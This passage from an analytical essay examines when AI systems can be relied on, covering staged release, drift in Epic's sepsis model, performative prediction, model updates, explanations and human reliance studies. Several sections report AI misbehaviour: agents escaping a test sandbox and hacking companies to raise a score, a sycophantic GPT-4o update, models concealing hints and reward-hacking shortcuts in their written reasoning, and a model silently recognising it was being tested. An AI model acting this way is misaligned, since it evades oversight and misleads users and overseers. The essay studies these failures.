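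Insurers would have trouble setting prices, though, because claims against last year's chatbot may be a poor guide to the risks of its replacement. Car insurers can study decades of accidents. Insurance also does not help victims trace harm. If they win only one case in five, removing the risk lowers the expected payout by $0.2 million, so the maker still has no reason to spend $0.5 million on removing it. An insurer could not plausibly cover the cost of a pandemic that began with an AI system's help, so the worst risks would still need some other control.

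### Staged release and expiry dates

Supporters of advance approval can respond to the objection that it causes delay by proposing gradual approval. A maker might first offer its system to a small group, and the regulator could allow wider use as evidence came in. If the possible harm is proportional to the number of users, limiting the system in the example to 5 percent of its users would limit the harm to $5 million, which its maker could pay. Some people would benefit at once, and the regulator would learn from actual use. *Regulating Black-Box Medicine* proposes a related approach for medical algorithms, in which developers disclose the information behind them so that hospitals and insurers can help the FDA evaluate them in practice.

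A state without advance rules may still intervene before release, but less predictably. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after US officials found its capabilities similar to those that had led to restrictions on two Anthropic models, which Anthropic suspended for several weeks. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI executives who had supported deregulation were calling the government's ad hoc crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed.

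Staged release does little against harm that a single user could cause, such as an attack planned with a model's help. It also comes too late if a system does damage while its maker is still testing it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment in July 2026 and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A rule that applied only to releases would not have stopped them, which is a good reason for Amodei's proposal to also cover training and internal use.

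Expiry dates address changes after approval. Permission would lapse after a fixed period, or when the maker replaced the model, unless the maker produced new evidence. Expiry dates would also guard against a known weakness of early approval. Marks's *Automating FDA Regulation* describes fast routes to drug approval that accept weaker evidence in return for a promise of closer scrutiny later. Such a promise is easy to neglect if the product stays on sale regardless. With an expiry date, the product would come off the market if the evidence didn't arrive, so the maker would have a reason to produce it on time.

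Hospitals would object if a regulator switched off a useful system because a report was late, and short permits would add to the fixed costs that Sacks complains about. A regulator could allow a grace period for late reports, and give longer permits to systems that change little and could do only modest harm. To choose a sensible permit length, it would need to know how quickly test results go out of date.

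## Whether past performance still counts after the system or its surroundings change

How quickly test results go out of date depends on what has changed since the test. The pharmacists who checked the chatbot's 3,000 answers tested one version of it, on the questions people were asking and against what doctors believed at the time. Since then, patients may have started asking different questions, the chatbot's advice may have changed what patients do, or the maker may have replaced the model.

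Distribution shift occurs when the cases a system is used on no longer resemble the cases it was trained and tested on. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes some ordinary causes. A hospital installs new record-keeping software that formats the same facts differently. Wealthier people move into a poor district, and the illnesses treated at its hospital change. A celebrity announces a rare diagnosis, and many more people go to their doctors about it. Changes like these may alter the model's error rate even though the model itself stays the same.

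### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Early treatment of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American medical records software company, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

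*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked Epic's sepsis scores against the records of 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The researchers measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen stay with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63. At the alarm threshold they examined, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, only about 12 percent of which involved sepsis, and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases. It identified 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time, or 7 percent of all sepsis cases.

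University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, attributing the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's to different definitions of sepsis, rather than to the years between their data. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A score that rises only after the doctor suspects sepsis is no use as a warning, so the Michigan team left such scores out. A later test, reported in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), used only data from before patients received treatment or medical tests, and on those data the model did no better than a coin toss.

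Epic's figure probably never described the job that hospitals wanted the model to do, so the fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 doesn't measure how fast a good record goes out of date. The model's performance also varied widely from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs between 0.47 and 0.83 from outside tests of this version, so in at least one setting the model did worse than guessing.

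Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version used the same fixed coefficients everywhere, while the second learns from each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. The first version, which ran silently in the background, had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84.

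This is an improvement, but a hospital still can't rely on another hospital's results. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, Michigan would have to set its alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37, so Michigan would catch fewer cases if it copied Emory's setting. Staff would also have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The headline figures also leave out some of the hardest patients, because the model gives no dependable score in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, that excluded 30 percent of the sepsis cases.

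Wong, Currey and colleagues advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients, and observe that hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them this way. Hospitals also don't always drop a tool after bad results. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

Even a local test's results stay valid for only a limited time. *Validation is not enough* argues that the usual checks, on held-back data, on a later period or at another hospital, give sound estimates for conditions like those of the check, but that routine care rarely preserves those conditions. The 2026 sepsis study can't show how long its figures will hold, because the researchers collected their data right after each hospital switched on the new version.

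### Predictions that change their own data

The 2026 figures may also slightly overstate the system's performance, as Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge. They counted a patient as having sepsis only if, among other things, doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to do both, which makes the alert more likely to be counted as correct. The effect was probably small, because recorded sepsis did not become more common after the switch and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version.

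This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the world that supplies its later data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general mathematical account of the problem and calls a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome. In the paper's main example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges a high interest rate to cover the risk, and the high rate makes default more likely.

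Companies usually respond to changing data by retraining, which means fitting the model again to whatever happened while the last version was in use. Whether this works depends on how strongly the predictions affect the outcomes. Suppose a bank predicts the number of defaults per 1,000 loans, and the actual number is on average

10 + eθ

where θ is the bank's last prediction and e is the strength of the feedback. The bank retrains by taking the last average outcome as its next prediction. If it starts by predicting 10, its predictions go as follows:

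| Feedback | Successive predictions | Where they settle |
|---|---|---|
| e = 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75, … | 20 |
| e = −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25, … | about 6.7 |
| e = 1.2 | 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7, … | nowhere |

A prediction matches its own outcome when θ = 10 + eθ, which gives θ = 10/(1 − e). With e = 0.5 this is 20, and each retraining halves the remaining gap. With e above 1, each retraining widens the gap until something outside the formula stops it, such as the fact that the bank can't have more defaults than loans. When e is negative, changing the prediction moves the outcome in the opposite direction. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of travel times. If an app predicts a quick journey, more drivers take that route and slow it down.

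Perdomo and colleagues prove a version of this for models with many adjustable settings. Let ε be the most that the data can move when the settings move by one unit. Let γ be the least curvature of the error around its lowest point, and β a limit on how fast the slope of the error can change as the settings or the data change. Each retraining then multiplies the distance from the stable settings by at most εβ/γ, so retraining is sure to settle if

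ε < γ/β

For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the limit in the bank example is 1. Beyond the limit, retraining can fail to settle. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that the same limit applies if the maker adjusts the model a little at a time instead of refitting it completely.

Sometimes retraining has no stable model to settle on. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is one half or more, and 1 whenever it is less. If the model predicts 1, the outcome is 0, so retraining makes it predict 0. The outcome is then 1, and the predictions keep alternating. Predicting one half every time would give the smallest error, but retraining never gets there. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that sudden jumps like the one at one half are common in practice. A lender's cut-off score would be an obvious source, since one point can decide whether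 somebody gets a loan.

The successful case is at least as worrying for anyone who relies on a test record. When the bank with e = 0.5 settles on 20, its predictions are right on average. An auditor who compared them with outcomes would find no problem, even though half of the defaults would not have happened without the predictions.

Aiming for the smallest possible error can make this worse. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast. If the coin's own bias and the forecast's influence are both 0.2 in their formula, retraining settles on a forecast of 75 percent, which matches the true chance of heads. A forecast of 83 percent raises the true chance to only 77 percent, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because the more lopsided coin is easier to predict. A company that cared only about its error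 score would therefore do better by exaggerating its forecasts and pushing people towards the predicted outcome. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that the gap between the forecast retraining settles on and the one with the least error can be arbitrarily large.

A good system can also look bad. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) discusses American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and give those pupils extra help. If the help works, the pupils graduate and the predictions look wrong. If a district retrained its model on those results without recording who had received help, the model might learn to rate similar pupils as low risk. In the same way, the pneumonia network rated asthma patients as safe because intensive care had improved their outcomes.

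It is unclear how often real systems come near the point where retraining fails. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a real credit dataset, but they had to model the borrowers' reactions, so their simulation doesn't measure e for any actual lender.

### A better model and worse decisions

Retraining responds to changes in a system's surroundings, but it also changes the system itself, so users have to get used to a different one. Hatherley introduced the term "update opacity" for cases where users cannot say why an update changed a system's answers, even if they are experts who have inspected it. Explaining the current answer doesn't help, because the explanation covers only one version of the system.

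Versions of a system can disagree over time or between sites. A doctor might enter the same symptoms and history for two patients, one before an update and one after, and get two different diagnoses. This could also happen on the same day if she works at two hospitals that have each trained their copy of the system on local data, as hospitals do with the second Epic model. She can't assume the newer version is more accurate. Hatherley cites evidence that adding training data sometimes lowers accuracy, and that presenting the same data in a different order can produce a substantially different model.

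Human experts also change their minds, often without telling anyone, and Hatherley agrees that this can do harm. Hatherley's example is the early months of COVID-19, when advice on protective equipment in hospitals kept changing without clear reasons and left doctors confused and distrustful. But a colleague can usually explain why her advice has changed, and her change of mind doesn't affect millions of decisions at once. The first difference is weaker for chatbots, because a chatbot will readily offer a reason, though perhaps not the true one.

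An update can make a system more accurate and still increase the number of errors its users miss. Suppose an old model makes 5 errors in every 100 cases, and its users have learned to catch 4 of them. The updated model makes only 3 errors. Users catch the one they recognise from the old model but miss the other 2, which are new. The error rate has fallen from 5 percent to 3 percent, but the number of uncaught errors has risen from 1 to 2 in every 100 cases.

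The outcome could be even worse, because the new model has corrected 3 of the 4 errors that users used to catch. If users keep overruling it in those cases out of habit, they will turn up to 3 right answers into wrong decisions, for a total of up to 5 wrong decisions instead of 1.

Real users show a similar pattern. Hatherley cites work by the computer scientist Gagan Bansal and colleagues, who found in 2019 that updates upset people's sense of when to rely on a system, so that people and system together became sharply less accurate until the users had adjusted. Bansal and colleagues proposed measuring an update's compatibility as

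cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right

In the example, the old model was right 95 times and the new one is right in 93 of those cases, so compatibility is about 98 percent. This high score can mislead, because the other 2 cases are the new uncaught errors. But a maker should not always choose the more compatible model. If nobody checks the outputs, the new model is better, because 3 errors get through instead of 5.

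This is a difficulty for the view that tested reliability is enough, at least if the test covers only the machine. A hospital that wants to know whether an update will help its patients has to test doctors working with the new version, including during their first weeks with it. If the maker updates the system every month, doctors may be in their first weeks with a new version most of the time.

### How much change to announce

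Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, consider what makers should tell users about updates. If they say nothing, people go on relying on habits that fit the old version. If they report every change, people stop reading. Ferrario and Hatherley propose that the maker choose in advance a set of measurements that define correct functioning, such as accuracy, stability across groups of patients, and security. The measurements place the system in one of a few broad levels. If an update moves it to a different level, that calls for reassessment or a return to the old version. If the level stays the same, users hear about an update only when

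total change in the measurements since release > a set threshold

Ferrario and Hatherley give the example of a system that advises emergency doctors whether to treat a stroke patient on the spot, transfer the patient to a specialist centre, or wait and re-evaluate. New software on the hospitals' scanners alters the images slightly, so the maker retrains the model on recent cases. Overall accuracy improves a little, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and its recommendations in borderline cases flip more often than before. Because doctors in an emergency have no time for technical documents, Ferrario and Hatherley would show them a short banner with the date of the update and a warning that advice on patients over 75 may differ. They would keep the full record for auditors.

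The record is partly meant to settle who is responsible. Suppose that four days after the update, a junior doctor who doesn't know about it follows the system's advice and keeps a patient who should have gone to the specialist centre, and the patient deteriorates. The maker can show that the system still met its standard, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when it installed the system, but neither can show that the doctor had any way of knowing what had changed.

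The scheme depends heavily on what the maker chooses to measure. In the earlier example, the error rate moved by 2 percentage points, so a threshold of 3 points on accuracy alone would not have triggered a notice. But the two versions differ on at least 6 cases in every 100 (4 corrected errors and 2 new ones), and a rule that counted changed answers would have triggered one. Ferrario and Hatherley accept that no single method fixes the right measurements or thresholds, and ask makers to document and justify their choices. They have not yet tested whether the banners improve anyone's decisions.

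The version used as the baseline also matters. Comparing the current system with the original release catches a large change made in many small steps. But a doctor who joined the hospital last month learned the system as it was then, so for her the relevant comparison is with that version.

### Chatbots that changed under the same name

In 2023 the computer scientists Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI offered under a single name. The March version was right 97.6 percent of the time when asked whether certain numbers were prime, and the June version 2.4 percent. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent. Many people took these results as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

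Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also computer scientists, replied that the study had confused ability with behaviour. Every number in the test was prime, so a model that nearly always answered "prime" would score very well and one that nearly always answered "not prime" would score very badly, even if neither could tell primes from other numbers. Many of the June programs had failed only because the model had added formatting marks around otherwise working code. The critics were right that these results did not show a loss of ability. But anyone whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically would still have found one day that it no longer worked, and that is what matters when deciding whether to rely on the system.

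The clearest case of an update that changed behaviour came two years later. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users by the company's count. The new version flattered users and, as OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

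OpenAI trains such models partly by scoring their replies and making replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The April update added a new score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, alongside changes to how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting flattery. This was also a feedback loop, because users tend to approve of replies that agree with them, and training on their approval made such replies more likely.

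The update generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The user trial was very unlikely to catch the problem, because people like a model that flatters them. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured flattery, and the company relied on the favourable results. Under OpenAI's own published principles, the model was not supposed to flatter people. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had released a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

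By Sunday, two days after completing the release, OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when it could not measure them exactly. It also promised to add tests for flattery, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let some volunteers try certain updates early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, but said it would announce even subtle updates from then on, with their known limitations.

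A disclosure threshold applied to the measurements OpenAI was then using would not have helped, because flattery was not one of them. Watching real use closely and keeping the old version ready did work. Middleton and colleagues list keeping such versions, which they call "last safe" checkpoints, among the techniques for making AI safer.

### Why a frozen model gets worse too

One response to an episode like this is to ask makers to leave a working system alone. Users can then learn its weaknesses once and keep using what they have learned. But a frozen model's record also goes out of date, as the chatbot's would if new research overturned its advice on painkillers. In the stroke example, the scanners changed first, and a frozen model would have been reading images unlike those it had learned from.

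Epic's first sepsis model had fixed coefficients based on data from 2013 to 2015, and its successor did better at all four health systems. Epic also changed the method and the definition of sepsis, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of age, but it does show how much performance organisations gave up by keeping the old version. A strict ban on changes would also have stopped OpenAI from withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o, because restoring the previous version was itself a change.

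The more useful choice is how, and how often, to update. Hatherley describes three arrangements in use or under discussion: occasional updates with little monitoring, constant monitoring with separate updates when needed, and a continuous flow of new data into the model. Constant monitoring with separate updates looks like the best default for systems that people rely on for serious decisions, because each update produces a definite new version to test before release and tell users about. Feedback may be another reason to update less often. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found in simulations that where predictions strongly affect the data, a model does better if its maker gathers more data between releases instead of releasing a new version after every observation. But the model then stays out of date for longer, and each update may be a bigger change for its users.

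### Keeping the evidence current

After an update, the pharmacists could reuse their earlier marking. They could put the same 3,000 questions to the new version and mark only the answers whose advice had changed. If the advice was the same in 2,940 cases, they would have 60 answers to mark. If all 60 were right, the old failure bound of 0.1 percent would apply to the new version too. This requires that the questions still represent what patients ask, that the relevant medical knowledge has not changed, and that the maker has not trained the new version on the test. Chatbots also word the same advice in different ways, so somebody has to compare the substance of the answers.

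Repeating old questions can't reveal a change in the world, so the pharmacists also need recent cases. One easy method is to compare the inputs a system now receives with those in its training data and raise an alarm when they differ too much. This works without waiting to learn which outputs were right. *TRIAGE* recommends monitoring the spread of a system's risk scores and its expressed confidence in the same way, and repeating the full validation periodically on new patients. But these alarms may not go off if patients keep asking the same questions after new research has changed the correct answer, so someone still has to check a random sample of recent outputs against current knowledge.

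The sample has to be large enough to show a change in the error rate. Suppose a system's error rate doubles from 1 percent to 2 percent. Among 100 checked outputs, the expected number of errors rises from 1 to 2, which could easily be chance. Among 1,000, it rises from 10 to 20, which would stand out because chance usually moves a count of 10 by about 3 either way. A hospital that checks 50 outputs a week would need 20 weeks to reach 1,000. If the maker replaces the model every month, the hospital cannot finish checking one version before the next arrives, so it has to check faster, accept less certainty or ask for fewer updates. Checking each important group separately takes longer still, but *TRIAGE* warns that a steady average can hide a decline among vulnerable patients.

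Feedback loops need a different kind of evidence, because more data from the same loop only repeats its effects. It helps to run a new model silently at first, so that its scores can't influence anyone, and compare the scores with what happens. Wong, Currey and colleagues could not run both sepsis models silently at once, because the hospitals depended on the alerts. A bank could instead lend on ordinary terms to a small random sample of the people its model rates as risky. If they default less often than similar borrowers who were charged a higher interest rate, the higher rate is probably causing some of the defaults.

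*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* lists many technical methods for detecting when medical AI has drifted, so a shortage of methods is not the main obstacle. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, indicates by its title that responsibility for monitoring is often unsettled. The work is hard to assign because keeping the performance record up to date requires both the maker, who knows when the model changed, and the hospital, which knows what happened to the patients.

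The results also have to reach the people who rely on the system. A notice naming the version that the pharmacists tested helps the patient only if she can also see which version is running now. She would then know to ask a pharmacist instead if the maker had replaced the model since the test.

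## Whether explanations and experience help users rely on systems correctly

A patient who can't find out which version of the chatbot she is using can still ask it to explain its answer and think back on how well its earlier answers turned out. Either would be valuable if it led her towards appropriate reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. But an explanation can misdescribe how the system reached its answer, and even an accurate one can leave her no better at spotting mistakes.

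### How after-the-fact explanations work

Most methods for explaining a trained model measure how its output depends on its input. Some alter one part of the input, such as an applicant's debts or a patch of a photograph, and record how much the output changes. Others calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel and draw the result as a heatmap, often called a saliency map. Both approaches score each part of the input, and people tend to read the highest-scoring parts as the system's reasons.

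Suppose a bank's model refuses anyone who has missed payments or has large debts, and an applicant has both. The model would still refuse her if she had only one of these problems, so a method that removes one factor at a time scores both at zero. Another common method, based on the Shapley values of game theory, adds the factors in every possible order and averages the difference each one makes. Whichever factor is added first causes the refusal and the other changes nothing, so each scores one half. Both calculations are correct, but the applicant could wrongly conclude from the first that neither factor mattered, and from the second that paying off her debts would get her halfway to a loan, although the model would still refuse her for the missed payments.

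When researchers disable one part of a neural network, another part may take over, so a part that matters can look unimportant. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and argues that it is widespread in neural networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis made so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance, so spots in the salmon's brain seemed to respond.

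The equivalent test for AI is to explain a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network with random weights that processed 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity could still tell favourable sentences from unfavourable ones better than chance, presumably because even a random network passes on some information about the words. Saliency maps have failed a similar test. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Julius Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that many aspects of the maps stayed the same when they randomised the model or its training labels, so those aspects can't show what the model learned.

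The obvious remedy is to run the same method on a randomised copy of the network and count only findings that go beyond those from the copy. This removes some false findings and shrinks others, but it can't show which of two explanations is right when both fit the real network equally well. Heatmaps can still suggest what to test. If one suggests that a scan classifier is reacting to a hospital's label in the corner of the image, an engineer can cover the label and see whether the output changes, though the patient usually has no way to do this.

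### Reasons that leave out the cause

Many recent chatbots write out their reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, tested how far readers can believe that reasoning. The researchers gave two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it or an answer key hidden in the question's formatting. If a model switched to the hinted answer when given the hint, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint.

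Claude mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25 percent of such cases, and R1 did so in 39 percent. For the more worrying hints, such as a message offering the answer through unauthorised access, the figures were 20 and 29 percent. Claude's reasoning tended to be longer when it left the hint out, so lack of space was not the cause. The researchers also trained models in six settings where a shortcut earned full marks for wrong answers. The models learned to take the shortcut more than 99 percent of the time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in their reasoning in fewer than 2 percent of cases.

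A model can use a hint without working anything out, so these figures may understate how much its written reasoning reveals on a hard problem that takes many steps. This objection is weaker for newer models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. It is still useful to find a bad reason in written reasoning, but a reader can conclude little from not finding one. For example, the patient may have typed that she was fairly sure one tablet would be fine, and the chatbot may have agreed because she said so, while citing only pharmacology.

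The pharmacology could still be correct whatever went on inside the model, and she could check it with a pharmacist. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, draw this distinction between explaining why an answer is right and explaining why the system gave it. Many users don't make the distinction. Of the 16 people they watched using ChatGPT, nine thought its responses included a more or less true account of how it had reached its answers. Three, all of whom knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected the idea.

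### Looking inside the model

If a model's own account can't be trusted, researchers can try to read its internal activity. The sparse autoencoder was a popular tool for this for several years. It is a second network that breaks the activity down into many separate features, only a few of them active at once, which people can then try to label. But researchers also found features that looked meaningful in networks with random weights, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that in many settings where the tool had seemed to help classify what a model was representing, it did no better than stronger ordinary methods. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team shifted from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks to problems on which it could measure progress.

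Anthropic's team has similarly changed its aims. In the statement of December 2026, Lindsey writes that the team long aimed to understand models completely by taking them apart into components, but that this has proved difficult. The team now wants its work to help with safety within about 18 months. It has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence against misbehaviour.

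*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such translator, which uses two copies of the model under study. The first turns a snapshot of the model's activity, a long list of numbers, into a written description. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for close reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original activity. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method turned up cases in which the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested, but its written output did not mention this. The researchers backed up these findings with other methods.

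The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. In principle, the two copies could settle on a private code in which a sentence about the weather reliably stood for something else and still allowed a perfect reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, which is evidence against a completely private code but doesn't guarantee that any particular sentence is true.

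Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence that networks jumble unrelated concepts together, and that people can now understand most individual neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. In the final layer of an older image model, almost no neurons made sense, but 99 to 100 percent did after ordinary improvements to the design. Cammarata presents this view as a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, knowing what each neuron responds to is much less than knowing why a chatbot approved one painkiller for one patient. The tools also require access to the model's internals, which the patient lacks, so for now she can benefit only if someone else uses them.

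### Do explanations improve people's decisions?

In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept a system's advice whether it was right or wrong. Many designers had hoped that explanations would help people catch a system's mistakes. About 1,600 people judged whether reviews of beers and books were favourable or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. A system about as accurate as they were gave them advice, with or without an explanation. The advice helped, but adding explanations brought no further improvement.

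Kim and colleagues found much the same with chatbots. They asked 308 American adults eight two-choice questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The answers included an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The last column below averages people's accuracy over Theta's right and wrong answers.

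| Theta's response | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | People's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Without sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, largely because the researchers had picked facts that most people in a pilot study got wrong, which made Theta's mistakes sound plausible. The comparison between rows is more informative. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires.

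It doesn't follow that chatbots should drop their explanations. Compared with sources alone, sources plus an explanation led people to accept 6.5 percentage points more of the right answers and 8.7 points more of the wrong ones. If Theta is right with probability a, adding the explanation therefore raises overall accuracy when

6.5 × a > 8.7 × (1 − a), so a > 0.57

This assumes that people would treat a better chatbot as they treated Theta, which is doubtful. But it shows that a display that helps people use a poor system can work badly with a good one. On the same assumption, people given sources and explanations by a chatbot that was right 90 percent of the time would be right only about 74 percent of the time, so they would do better to accept all its answers.

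Sources help most when people open them, but according to the click records, 189 of the 308 people never opened one, and people clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked got the right answer 37 percent of the time, against 24 percent for those who didn't. Some of that gap may exist because careful people click more. Even 37 percent is rather low, given that the pages they opened were mostly accurate and relevant. In ordinary use the pages may be worse. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, point out that a citation lets users check a claim only if they can tell whether the source supports that claim.

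Contradictions also helped people reject wrong answers. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil gave its population as about 213 million out of 430 million South Americans, or roughly half, but also included the claim that it was more than two thirds. People still accepted 70 percent of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83 percent of those whose explanations were wrong but consistent.

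### Too much reliance and too little

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Adding a person lowered performance when the AI was the better of the two, but the combination usually beat both when the person was better. Whether the AI's output came with an explanation made no significant difference. The combinations did worst on tasks that involved choosing between options. Results for creating things, such as text, were more promising but too uncertain to show a gain.

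A user can make a good system's results worse by overruling it. Suppose a system answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its user overrules 20 of its answers. If 5 of those 20 were wrong, she corrects 5 mistakes but turns 15 right answers into wrong ones, so the number of correct answers falls from 90 to 80. Overruling helps only if the system is wrong in more than half of the cases where she does it. With a very accurate system, she has to be very good at spotting its mistakes to achieve that.

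A 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases using either their usual resources or those resources plus GPT-4. The median score was 74 percent without GPT-4 and 76 percent with it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had GPT-4 may have lost accuracy because they apparently failed to use much of what it could offer, though some may not have known how to prompt it, and written cases are tidier than real patients.

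In experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015, people who had seen a statistical model make forecasting errors were less willing to use it than people who had not, even when they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. Karnatak and colleagues discuss this aversion alongside the opposite failure, complacency, in which users defer to faulty advice. The same person can show both. A doctor might reject a correct diagnosis because the system once got an easy case wrong, and later accept a wrong one when busy.

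Experience only partly protects users from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Every group was right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and about 46 percent among the most experienced.

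### Calibration debt

The longer the patient uses the chatbot, the worse she may become at judging when to believe it. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes this problem as "calibration debt", a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance independent evidence would justify. The gap grows because each satisfactory answer makes the next one easier to accept. Severe failures could correct this, but they may be so rare that most users never see one.

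Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 2,000 answers and the patient asks it 200 questions. The chance that she sees no dangerous answer is

(1 − 1/2,000)^200 ≈ 0.90

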